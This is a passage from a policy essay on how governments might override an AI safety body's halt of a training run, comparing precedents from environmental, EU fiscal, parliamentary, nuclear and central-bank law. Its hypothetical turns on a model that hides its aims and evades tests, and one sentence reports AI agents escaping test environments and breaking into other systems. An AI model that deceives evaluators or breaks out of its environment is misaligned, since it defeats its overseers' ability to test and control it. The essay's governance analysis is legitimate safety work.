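The next exemption, in 1992, covered 13 of 44 proposed timber sales in the Oregon habitat of the northern spotted owl. Before the vote, the newspaper's *Panel Will Consider Timber Harvesting in Spotted Owl Habitat* had suggested that the committee would probably approve the sales, because most of its members represented interests unlikely to side with environmentalists. The committee approved those 13 by five votes to two, and one more vote against would have stopped them.

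Environmental groups went to court, alleging that the White House had pressured committee members. Their lawyer cited anonymous officials who said the pressure might have changed at least one vote, which would have been enough to decide the result. The committee neither admitted nor denied the contacts. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (Reinhardt, 1993), a federal appeals court ruled that such private lobbying would be illegal and sent the case back for a hearing on whether it had happened.

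Reinhardt also pointed out that the president can dismiss the federal officials on the committee, who hold six of its seven seats. An exemption needs five votes, so if a president could count on all six officials, the threshold would not be a check on the president. In 1992, William Reilly, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency, voted against the exemption even though, according to the groups' lawyer, White House staff had met him twice before the vote. The threshold therefore gave some protection even on a committee made up mostly of one person's appointees, but a single vote would have changed the result.

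The latest exemption relied on a separate clause rather than the five-vote rule. Under that clause, the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. On 13 March 2026 the Secretary sent the committee such a finding for oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. The committee met on 31 March. The Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026) records that the committee concluded that the usual application process and tests did not apply, and approved the exemption unanimously. The meeting took 15 minutes, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts* (2026).

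In 2025 the wildlife specialists let the drilling continue but attached protective measures, because they found that without precautions it could threaten the survival of Rice's whale, a species with about 51 animals left. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), the Secretary argued that lawsuits about endangered species might stop production in the Gulf, which would harm military readiness and help adversaries such as Iran and Russia. The Yale article calls the link to military operations tenuous and reports that the oil industry does not seem to have asked for the exemption.

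Several groups have sued. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law does not make clear whether the committee must still follow the full process when it receives a national-security finding. In a separate case in June 2026, a federal judge dismissed a challenge to the specialists' 2025 analysis because the exemption had left nothing to decide (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*).

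A consortium's charter could easily contain a similar clause, since defence ministries would want one. But a defence minister would invoke it by citing something like a rival 90 days behind. The exception would then cover most of the halts governments badly wanted to lift, and the supermajority requirement would protect only the halts they cared less about.

### Votes to lift a halt and votes to keep it

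A supermajority rule protects a halt only if governments need two thirds of the vote to lift it. If they need two thirds to keep the halt in force, a group of more than one third of them can end it by withholding their votes.

In the earlier example, suppose the halt ends unless six of the nine states vote to keep it, and every state that doesn't back an override votes to keep it. Governments then end 97% of false alarms, but also 52% of justified halts. If it instead takes six votes to lift the halt, the figures are 73% and 10%, even though the governments hold the same opinions. Abstentions widen the gap, because an undecided state helps to preserve the halt when lifting it takes six votes, but helps to end it when keeping it takes six.

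The European Union has tried both rules on its members. Countries that use the euro have agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors the budgets and recommends action against countries that break the limit. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then decides by vote. Under the original rules, each further step against a country needed two thirds of the weighted votes, excluding that country's own.

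In November 2003 the European Commission recommended stronger measures against France and Germany, which had both exceeded the EU's deficit limit. Each could vote in the other's case, and enough other governments sympathised that the recommendations did not get the required two-thirds majority. The ministers then suspended both procedures. In July 2004 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension because the ministers had departed from the procedure in the treaty. But the court did not treat the failure to reach a majority as a decision that anyone could challenge, so the governments could have lawfully achieved much the same result by failing to agree.

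After the debt crisis, *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011* (European Parliament and Council, 2011) reversed the voting rule for penalties on euro countries. A government facing a penalty used to need enough allies to block its adoption, but now needs a qualified majority, the EU's version of a supermajority, to reject it. A companion law on economic imbalances works in the same way. According to its wording in Parltrack, a database of EU legislation, a fine that the Commission recommends counts as adopted unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within 10 days. Only euro countries vote, and Chapter VII of Regulation 1173/2011, *General Provisions*, excludes the country concerned.

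The EU fined no country for its deficit between 2011 and the next overhaul of the rules in 2024, even though the reform had seemed likely to make fines almost automatic. It came closest in 2016, when the Council agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The Commission then had to recommend a fine, but it set the amount at zero, so the ministers had no penalty to reject.

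Reversing the vote made the Commission's recommendation much more powerful, which gave governments more reason to influence it before it was issued. Other explanations are possible, since both economies were recovering from a severe recession and a fine would have made their deficits slightly worse. The EU did issue a fine on another matter under the same regulation. After the Commission investigated manipulated Spanish statistics, the Council, which Parltrack describes as having the final say on such fines, fined Spain about €19 million in 2015. Governments were therefore willing to punish one of their own when the Commission asked them to, at least when the sum was modest and the offence was clear.

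For a consortium, the equivalent rule would be that a halt stands unless two thirds of the votes reject it within 10 days. If members do nothing, the halt stays in place. In the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty, by contrast, the limit expires if governments do nothing. On paper, the reversed majority is one of the strongest protections short of an absolute veto.

The EU's experience suggests that governments facing such a rule would put pressure on the safety body, perhaps to call a test result inconclusive or to ask for more data instead of ordering a halt. No override vote would take place, and outsiders might conclude that the system was working well. With a strong threshold, safety experts therefore need terms of office and budgets that don't depend on the next decision, so that they are free to displease the governments. It would also help to require the safety body to record each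 serious warning from its staff, including those that did not lead to a halt.

### A threshold that rises

Anthropic has a supermajority override in its corporate structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, gains the power in stages to elect a majority of the board. In 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required share would rise as the Trust's power grew. It reasoned that early mistakes in the design would need correcting, while later the stakes would be higher and there would be less need to experiment.

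The 2023 description did not give the percentages, so outsiders could not work out how many investors an override would take. That number would also depend on who held voting shares, as in Forethought's plan. If large investors own stock without votes, the remaining holders can reach a given percentage more easily.

This override is also broader than a vote to lift a halt, because it lets stockholders change the trustees' body itself rather than reverse one of its decisions. A consortium's charter needs rules for both. If lifting a halt takes seven votes out of nine but replacing the safety body's members takes only five, governments with five votes can appoint new experts and wait for them to lift the halt. The threshold for changing the safety body or its powers should be at least as high as the threshold for overruling it.

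The rising threshold might suit a consortium well. At first, nobody knows how often the safety body will raise false alarms, and the models are probably less dangerous, so five votes out of nine might be enough to lift a halt. The charter could raise this to six and then seven as models reached capabilities the founders had listed in advance. The increases would have to be automatic, because if each one needed a new vote, the governments would be deciding whether to give up power just when they had most reason to keep it.

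## Override after a delay

A delaying veto makes governments wait to lift a halt instead of requiring them to gather more votes. Forethought would give the United States 52% of the votes. If the veto lasts 30 days and a simple majority can then lift the halt, the United States could restart a run alone on day 31, but no earlier.

A lapse rule, like the one in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, can set the same 30 days, but the halt then ends if governments do nothing. Under a delaying veto, governments must wait out the 30 days before they can vote to lift the halt. To guarantee that delay, a charter has to state that nothing lifts the halt before the deadline and that only a vote lifts it afterwards.

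### What the wait could buy

The most concrete benefit of the delay is time for more testing. In the invented case, the safety body could repeat the tests that raised the alarm, invite outside evaluators to run their own, and examine copies of the model saved earlier in the run to find out when the behaviour began. Thirty days might be enough to discover that the original test was faulty, but probably not to work out how to train a model that doesn't hide its aims.

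People who want to slow AI development usually want delays much longer than 30 days. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment (making models behave as intended). He thought extra time would have helped little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone significantly and researchers had little to study. By that reasoning, a 30-day delay would help a safety body more if it had a suspicious model to study than if it had only a general worry.

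A delay that produces good evidence reduces the risk of both lifting a justified halt and leaving a false alarm in place, while a higher vote threshold reduces the first risk but increases the second. In the earlier example with nine equal votes, suppose a month of tests raises each state's chance of backing an override from 0.7 to 0.8 if the halt is a false alarm, and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.3 if the halt is justified. A simple majority then lifts 98% of false alarms instead of 90%, and 10% of justified halts instead of 27%. Requiring six votes without a delay also lifts only 10% of justified halts, but it lifts just 73% of false alarms.

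The delay can also backfire if the model hides its aims well enough to pass the new tests. If that raised each state's chance of backing an override to 0.7, a simple majority would lift 90% of justified halts, and a vote on the first day would have been better. The safety body could guard against this by announcing at the start of the halt which test results would change its mind, and by leaving out any test that a deceptive model could easily pass.

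The possibility that governments will judge more calmly after a delay is a weaker argument for waiting. Thirty days do prevent them from restarting a run because of one alarming briefing, and give them time to check whether the rival really is 90 days behind. But a cooling-off period works best when the reason for haste fades, as anger does. Here the rival may be 30 days closer by the time of the vote, so the governments could be under more pressure than when the halt began.

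A delay also gives doubtful states time to find each other, send their own advisers to look at the data and consult their parliaments. But the states that want to restart the run have the same 30 days, and the largest funder has more to offer or threaten. Extra time tends to help whichever side is short of votes, which under a two-thirds rule may well be the side seeking the override.

The 30-day delay won't work if the delegates spend half of it waiting for information. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A charter could start the 30 days only when every government has received the test results, which would give the project's managers a reason to send them promptly.

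### Thirty days out of ninety

If a halt stops all the consortium's work and the rival keeps its pace, each day of it shortens the lead by a day, so three 30-day halts would eliminate the 90-day lead.

The same delay matters much less when the lead is longer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 30-day delay would use about 17% of a 6-month lead and about 8% of a 12-month lead.

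However, the rival might not keep to its current pace. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing model weights or copying research secrets. If the consortium's security is that poor, it may lose its 90-day lead even without a halt, and it might do better to use some of that time to protect the model.

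The consortium might also make up the lost time. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which may let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. With that advantage, the consortium would gain 0.9 days on its rival for every day it worked and could make up for a 30-day halt in about 33 days, but without it the consortium might never catch up.

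If work continues despite a warning, an accident may stop it later anyway, and for longer than the halt that delegates complain about. Parrack notes that OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release after its agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The assumption that all work stops during a halt matters even more than the rival's pace. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, no incident had forced the delay, and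 the company would wait longer if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work such as alignment.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay has little effect on the pace of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

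The estimate comes from a computer model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), that forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as fully automated coding and superintelligence. The model's main quantity is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute automated coding requires. At first they extrapolated from the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they came to prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speedup, so that a programmer working 1.5 times as fast counts as 0.5. They then estimate how quickly this number doubles and extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect of an automated coder.

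Many of these inputs are guesses, so the forecasters use wide ranges and report the median result. They can then add a policy to the model and see how much later each milestone arrives.

The six-week delay sets Anthropic back only two or three days because the company delayed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

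A halt in the consortium might work similarly. Two to three days out of 42 is 5% to 7%, and at that rate a 30-day halt to one run would shorten the lead by about two days, provided that other research continued. The comparison is crude because Anthropic had not yet begun its run, whereas the consortium would be stopping partway through one and might have no other model of the same size. But a delegate who argues that a 30-day halt would use up a third of the lead is describing the worst case.

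The two-to-three-day figure also doesn't measure what Anthropic's safety staff achieve in six weeks. In the hypothetical case, the safety body wants a month to examine one model, and it can take that month even if the rest of the field doesn't slow down.

Anthropic's other delay applies to each model that advances the frontier. For 14 days after training such a model, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law eventually require 60 to 90 days. These waits add up over successive models, so they postpone the milestones by more than a single late training run does. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of limiting computing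 power for capabilities research.

| Measure | Estimated postponement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence: 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence: 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
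| At most 15% of computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement of AI: about a year | Larsen and Dean |

All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they do not confirm one another. Häggström (2026), a critic of Anthropic, reached a similar order of magnitude by multiplication in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumed that six more generations of models would follow before people lost control, and that all progress would stop during each 14-day wait. The total delay is 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence is less than half that, because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

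A halted run leaves thousands of chips idle, and a charter could make the wait more useful by letting the safety body use them until the halt ends. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In a scenario where fast development would lead to catastrophe with 75% probability, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduced this to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule that also slowed capabilities research was at most one percentage point better. These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions about what safety research can achieve.

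### The House of Lords

Britain has had a delaying veto for more than a century. The unelected House of Lords could once block any bill from the elected House of Commons. The Parliament Act 1911 ended that power over most legislation. A bill that the Commons passed in three successive sessions, over at least two years, could become law without the Lords' consent. The Parliament Act 1949 reduced this to two sessions and one year.

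The Commons therefore has to pass substantially the same bill again after the wait. A consortium could copy this by requiring one vote to begin an override and another, after 30 days, to complete it. A government that changed its mind after seeing the new tests could vote differently the second time.

Between 1911 and 2004, only seven acts became law in this way, after the delay failed to persuade the Commons to give up. The delay's influence is easier to see in ordinary bargaining between the two houses, since a government that wants a law soon may accept an amendment rather than wait. A safety body with a delaying veto might similarly obtain extra safeguards in return for lifting a halt early, if the charter allowed it.

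One of the seven acts would have given Ireland self-government. While the Lords held it up from 1912 to 1914, its opponents in Ulster used the delay to raise a large volunteer force and smuggle in rifles. The act passed in September 1914, but Parliament suspended it at once because of the First World War, and it never took effect. Defenders of delays want the losing side to have time to organise, but not to arm itself.

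The government used the 1911 procedure to pass the 1949 act, another of the seven, which shortened the Lords' delay against their wishes. Britain's highest court upheld the act in 2005. A consortium's charter could have the same weakness if a majority that had waited 30 days could also vote to cut the next wait to three days. The 1911 act makes one exception, under which the Lords can still block a bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years. A charter could likewise bar the majority from using the override to change the waiting period or the safety body.

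The Lords' power also grows as an election approaches. If a bill is introduced less than a year before the election, a one-year delay can kill it unless the government wins and brings it back. Similarly, a 30-day halt is a modest obstacle when the consortium's lead is a year, but close to an absolute veto when the lead is 30 days.

### A notice period that North Korea counted twice

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, lets a state leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but the state must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice. The government must wait before it frees itself from a safety restriction, as it would under a delayed override, although in this case no expert body has halted anything.

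North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after international inspectors asked to examine two sites they suspected of holding nuclear waste. In May the Security Council called on it to reconsider, and in June American diplomats met its representatives in New York. North Korea suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, and the following year agreed to freeze its plutonium production. The three-month notice period had given both sides a deadline and enough time to negotiate before it.

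That agreement collapsed in late 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Other governments disputed this, but a full notice period would probably have made little difference. It would have ended on 10 April, and the Security Council met on 9 April without acting. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

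The notice period for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the same length when North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and again in 2003. North Korea was willing to bargain the first time, but by the second it had already expelled the inspectors. A 30-day delay before an override would likewise achieve little if the funding states used it to shut the safety body out of the data centre, so the charter should guarantee the body's access until the vote.

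Governments might start an override, suspend it and resume it months later with only one day left to wait, much as North Korea did with its notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If they could give notice before any halt existed, they might also do so at the start of every training run and have no waiting left when a halt came. The waiting period should therefore begin only after a halt, and restart in full if the governments suspend or drop their attempt and later resume it.

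### When 30 days is too long

The faster AI progresses, the more of its lead the consortium could lose during a fixed delay. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. The forecasters expect AI to be able to take over AI research entirely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If the consortium's rival doubled its speed, it could cover a 90-day gap in 45 days, so a 30-day halt would use up two thirds of the consortium's lead. If the rival tripled its speed, the same halt would use up the whole lead.

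But a model that improves this quickly also gives the safety body more to investigate, and human experts do not speed up to match. Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified agency could make the waiting period of 60 to 90 days much longer, but not shorter. Funding states would probably want a clause that shortens it.

The US Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify Congress 30 days before formally offering most large arms sales, which gives Congress time to object. The president can skip the wait by declaring an emergency that affects national security. In May 2019 the Trump administration did this for 22 transfers, worth about $8 billion, to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Congress voted to block some of the sales, but the president vetoed its resolutions. The State Department's inspector general later found that the department had followed the legal procedure,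 but did not judge whether there had been an emergency, a term the act doesn't define.

A consortium would have the same problem if the governments that wanted an override could also declare the emergency. The Parliament Act 1911 offers a better model. It lets the Lords delay a bill that deals purely with taxes or public spending for only one month, but the Speaker of the Commons, who chairs its debates, decides which bills qualify. In a consortium, a panel of judges could decide what counts as an emergency. The charter could also exclude any danger that the founders knew about when they signed. They knew that they might have a rival 90 days behind, so that alone shouldn't count.

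An emergency is more plausible when the safety body halts a deployment than when it halts training. If hospitals or power companies already rely on a model, thirty days without it might do serious harm, whereas the main losses from interrupting a training run are money and time. An emergency clause could therefore apply only to deployments and leave the full wait in place for training.

### Repeated halts

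A safety body could turn a delaying veto into an absolute one by ordering a new halt on day 31. In the invented case, it could use up the whole lead with three halts without persuading a majority of governments that the model was dangerous.

The Lords can't restart the delay by rejecting a bill again, because the wait applies to the bill and not to each rejection. Once the Commons has met the conditions, another refusal by the Lords has no effect. This rule is harder to apply to a training run, since the model changes as it learns and may develop a new fault after the governments restart training. The charter could let governments vote immediately to override a second halt based on the same evidence, but require another full wait if the safety body has found something new.

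That rule alone would reward the safety body for holding evidence back. If it had two worrying test results, it could delay a run for 60 days by reporting them one at a time, but only 30 by reporting them together. A limit on the total wait for each run, say 45 days, would reduce this incentive and use up at most half of the consortium's 90-day lead. The safety body could still stop the machines after reaching the limit, but the governments could vote to restart them the same day.

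## Override with published reasons

Governments that have waited out a delaying veto can still lift the halt without explaining why. A published-reasons rule requires them to explain the decision publicly. The rule adds little delay and requires no extra votes, so whether it restrains anyone depends on its details.

| What the charter must settle | A version that costs governments little | A more demanding version |
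|---|---|---|
| Who signs | An official, on behalf of the whole board | The head of government of each state that voted for the override |
| What they must state | That they considered the safety body's view | Which findings they reject, on what evidence, and what risk they accept |
| Who receives the statement | The consortium's own board | The safety body, every member state and their parliaments |
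| By when | As soon as practicable | Before the work restarts |
| Whether the safety body may answer | No | Yes, in a reply that goes to the same readers |

In the hypothetical case, the nine governments could satisfy a weak requirement to publish reasons by writing that they had weighed the test results and found the risk acceptable. A stricter requirement would make them say whether they think the test was faulty, or whether they accept that the model may be hiding its aims and want to continue anyway. The safety body could use data to answer a claim that the test was faulty. Parliaments can judge for themselves whether to take the risk, since that is a political question.

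### Why a written statement might hold governments back

A signature makes a particular person responsible. A prime minister who has signed a statement that a possibly deceptive model should keep training can't easily blame the experts or the other eight governments later. But this responsibility only deters a signer who expects to be around for the consequences and who fears blame for an accident more than blame for losing the race. A leader who respects a halt will also have to justify that decision if the rival finishes first.

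Once the reasons for an override are published, parliaments and partner governments can question the decision. This restrains the signer only if these bodies understand the reasons, disagree with them and can impose some penalty. Some audiences may approve of the override. In a country that fears a rival, a leader might gain votes by announcing that a committee of experts would not be allowed to stop the work.

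The statement also leaves a record, so a later inquiry can compare what the governments wrote with what they knew. That is useful after a modest failure, but the worst accidents with AGI might leave nobody able to hold an inquiry. The record can also show that the safety body was wrong. If the governments wrote that a test was faulty and later work proves them right, the experts need a better test.

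Writing the statement may matter even if few people read it. One of the nine governments might think the test was wrong, while another accepts the result but fears the rival more than the danger the test found. Both could vote to override without noticing that they disagree, but they would struggle to sign the same explanation.

### A duty to answer nuclear safety experts

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose advice the US Energy Department must answer but need not accept, has worked under a rule of this kind since 1988. It oversees about 100 facilities. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, its founding law contains steps meant to make its advice hard to ignore. The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) lays down the procedure:

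1. The Board sends the Secretary of Energy a draft recommendation with its supporting data. The Secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The Board sends the final recommendation and publishes it. The public has 30 days to comment.
3. Within 45 days of publication, the Secretary states in writing whether he accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part, and publishes the answer. The Board can allow up to 45 days more.
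4. If the Secretary rejects any part, the Board either reaffirms the recommendation or revises it.
5. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision. He must publish the decision with his reasoning and send both to six committees of Congress.

If the Secretary accepts a recommendation, he has 90 days to produce a plan and normally a year to carry it out. If he decides that carrying it out would cost too much or interfere with the production of nuclear weapons, he has to report that to the president and the committees.

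If the Board reaffirmed at once and the Secretary used all the time the law allows without an extension, the exchange would take about 105 days, longer than the consortium's 90-day lead. The delay does not harm production because the facilities keep running throughout, but a consortium could not use the same timetable for a halt that stops its machines.

The law has a quicker route for an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety. The Board sends its recommendation to the president as well as the Secretary, the Secretary gives the president his view, and the president decides. The president must promptly tell the six committees what he decided and why. The U.S. Code sets no number of days for these steps. A consortium might also refer more serious cases to higher officials, so that a minister could answer a routine objection but only heads of government could override a halt called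 because a model hides its aims.

### How often the Secretary has said no

For three decades the Secretary never rejected a recommendation outright. The first outright rejection came in September 2019, according to Savannah River Site Watch, a campaign group in South Carolina. The Board had made 48 recommendations well before then, according to *A General Description*, an account of its work. The department had previously resisted parts of the Board's advice. In 2011, for example, the Board considered that the department had rejected one part of a recommendation, about large-scale tests for a nuclear waste treatment plant.

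The refusal concerned buildings at the Savannah River Site that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The Board warned that an accident there could cause radiation sickness or death in a significant number of people. The Department of Energy replied in its *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision and Supporting Reasoning* that its existing safety work already dealt with the problem and that further work would duplicate it. The Board reaffirmed its advice on 5 December 2019, writing that the department's plans would not fully address the danger to workers. The department refused again on 3 January 2020.

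The department followed the procedure, but in ways that weakened it. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that makes nuclear weapons, signed both refusals on the Secretary's behalf, so neither carried the Secretary's name. The law gives 30 days for the final decision but sets no deadline for publishing the reasoning. The reasoning appeared in the Federal Register (2020), the government's official journal, on 11 June 2020, 160 days after the decision and exactly a year after the original warning. If the consortium's charter also set no deadline for publishing reasons, the nine states could restart the run and wait to explain why until after the rival had caught up.

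Congress received the reasons but, as ExchangeMonitor's *Energy Dept. Again Rejects DNFSB Tritium Recommendation* (2020) pointed out, could not make the department accept the advice. Later that June, the Board answered with a staff evaluation that, according to Savannah River Site Watch (2020), criticised the measures the department had cited in its refusal. In 2023 it asked for a yearly report on progress at the site. The Board could keep pressing its case after the refusal, but it had no power to make the department accept its advice.

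A Secretary can avoid the duty to give reasons by accepting a recommendation and doing little about it, so one outright refusal in three decades doesn't necessarily mean that the duty works well. In February 2020 the Board objected to planned changes in the department's nuclear safety rules. The department accepted the recommendation in part and adopted its new rules that October. The Board revised its recommendation, and in September 2021 a new Secretary accepted all of it. In the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021), she maintained that the existing rules were adequate and would not commit to changing them, but promised to analyze whether to propose changes. By July 2026 parts of the resulting plan were overdue.

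The number of refusals also depends on how many recommendations the Board makes. It made about four a year in its first decade. GAO reported that the most recent one, as of September 2025, dated from January 2024. The Board had lost most of its members by September 2025, which may explain the lack of new recommendations better than caution does.

In 2026 the department took an even easier course by not replying. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress in July that it had never had more difficulty getting information. In six months the department had explicitly refused eight requests for access. It had answered only three of the Board's formal demands for reports, and had met none of the commitments that had come due under its plans for carrying out accepted recommendations. The yearly report on the tritium buildings was among the missing documents. In April the Board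 wrote to the Secretary asking how he would resolve these problems, and he did not answer.

The department can stay silent because the Board's objections don't stop anything. Under a consortium's published-reasons rule, a government that said nothing would leave the halt in place. It could still get around the rule by withholding test data from the safety body, leaving its experts without grounds to order a halt.

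### Directives to central banks

Several countries have given elected governments a way to openly overrule the experts who set interest rates. Canada's version came out of a 1961 dispute between John Diefenbaker's government and James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada. Coyne kept credit tight while unemployment was high, and gave speeches criticising the country's economic policies. The law was unclear about who had final authority. Ministers had told Parliament that monetary policy was the bank's responsibility, which let them avoid blame but left them without a lawful way to change it.

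The government asked Coyne to resign, arguing in part that the bank's directors had improperly raised his pension. He refused. Ministers then introduced a bill declaring his post vacant, and the House of Commons passed it without hearing him. The Senate, where the opposition Liberals had a majority, let him testify and rejected the bill in July. Coyne resigned immediately afterwards, saying the Senate had vindicated him.

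His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on published terms. The bank would run monetary policy, but if it and the government could not settle a serious disagreement, the government could direct the bank. A governor who could not carry out the direction in good conscience should resign. Parliament wrote a power of direction into law in 1967. A government that wants a different policy can now order one openly without removing the governor.

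Other countries have similar powers, with different demands on the government.

| Law | What the government must do | Who sees the order | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1967 | Consult the governor, get cabinet approval and issue a written directive in specific terms | The public at once; Parliament within 15 days if it is sitting | A period stated in the directive |
| Australia, 1959 | Try to reach agreement, obtain the bank board's written view, then issue an order through the Governor-General | Both houses within 15 sitting days, with statements from the government and the board | No fixed limit |
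| New Zealand, 1989 | Issue an order that gives the bank a different economic objective | The public and parliament | Up to 12 months, renewable |
| United Kingdom, 1998 | Consult the governor and be satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it | Parliament, which must approve it within 28 days | Up to three months |

Most of these laws require the order to be published, but not the reasons for it. A Canadian finance minister must state exactly what the bank has to do, but does not have to explain why. Australia comes closest to the demanding rule for a consortium, because parliament receives the government's and the board's arguments together. But its houses often sit for only a few weeks at a time, so the 15 sitting days allowed can take months.

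The British law is meant to limit the reasons a government may give for an override. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, doubt that this can work, because people will disagree about which circumstances are extreme and an opportunistic government can exploit the disagreement. They prefer an independent committee whose members serve overlapping terms. In their model, new members who are tempted to let inflation rise keep it down at first to earn a reputation for toughness, but let it rise if the economy suffers a large enough shock. The committee is therefore strict in normal times and flexible in a crisis without any override. A safety body might behave similarly if its members cared about their reputations, but the model gives no reason to think a crisis is a good time to be more lenient about a dangerous AI system.

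### What unused powers tell us

No government has used any of these four powers. One explanation is that the powers work as intended, and ministers accept the bank's policy rather than give an order in public. But the non-use is also consistent with at least three other explanations.

A central bank governor who expects a directive may cut interest rates a little to avoid it. The minister then gets much of what he wanted without publishing any reasons.

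Governments also have less visible ways than an override to influence a central bank. After New Zealand's 1996 election, the new government and the central bank agreed to raise the top of the inflation target from 2% to 3%. In December 2023, another new government removed employment from the bank's objectives through ordinary legislation. Canada's Liberals took office in 1993 and could not agree with the central bank's governor, John Crow, on terms for reappointing him, so they appointed his deputy when his term ended a few months later.

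The remaining possibility is that the price is so high that the power barely exists. Investors might read a directive as a sign that the government had lost control of inflation, and sell the currency before the bank had carried it out. That would protect the bank in a bad dispute as well as a good one. (How high the price of an override ought to be is the subject of a theory by the economist Susanne Lohmann.)

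Recent arguments over reform suggest that politicians still take these powers seriously. In 2023 a review of Australia's central bank recommended abolishing the power to overrule it, and the government introduced a bill to abolish it. Critics, including former treasurers, objected that elected ministers should keep the power as a last resort. In September 2024 the Greens, whose votes the government needed, called on the treasurer to use the power to lower interest rates. He refused, and the law parliament passed that November left the power in place. In Britain, ministers planned a new power to make financial regulators change their rules, but dropped the plan in November 2022 after regulators warned that it would damage their independence.

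A consortium could learn more than the central banks' record shows if its charter required the safety body to log every government request to soften, postpone or withdraw a halt. If the override went unused, an empty log would suggest that governments respected the experts, while a full one would mean they were probably getting their way in private.

### When declaring an override becomes routine

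Canada has another override, the notwithstanding clause in section 33 of its 1982 Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which legislatures have used many times. The clause lets the federal Parliament or a provincial legislature keep a law in force even if the law violates certain rights, including freedom of expression and religion. The law must openly declare that it applies despite those rights. The declaration expires after five years, but the legislature can renew it.

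Many of the politicians who accepted the clause expected the required declaration to keep its use rare. For a long time, they seemed to be right outside Quebec. The table shows how many laws provinces and territories other than Quebec passed using the clause.

| Years | Laws | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–1999 | 2 | Yukon (1982), Saskatchewan (1986) |
| 2000–2017 | 1 | Alberta (2000) |
| 2018–2025 | 6 | Saskatchewan (2018, 2023), Ontario (2021, 2022), Alberta (twice in 2025) |

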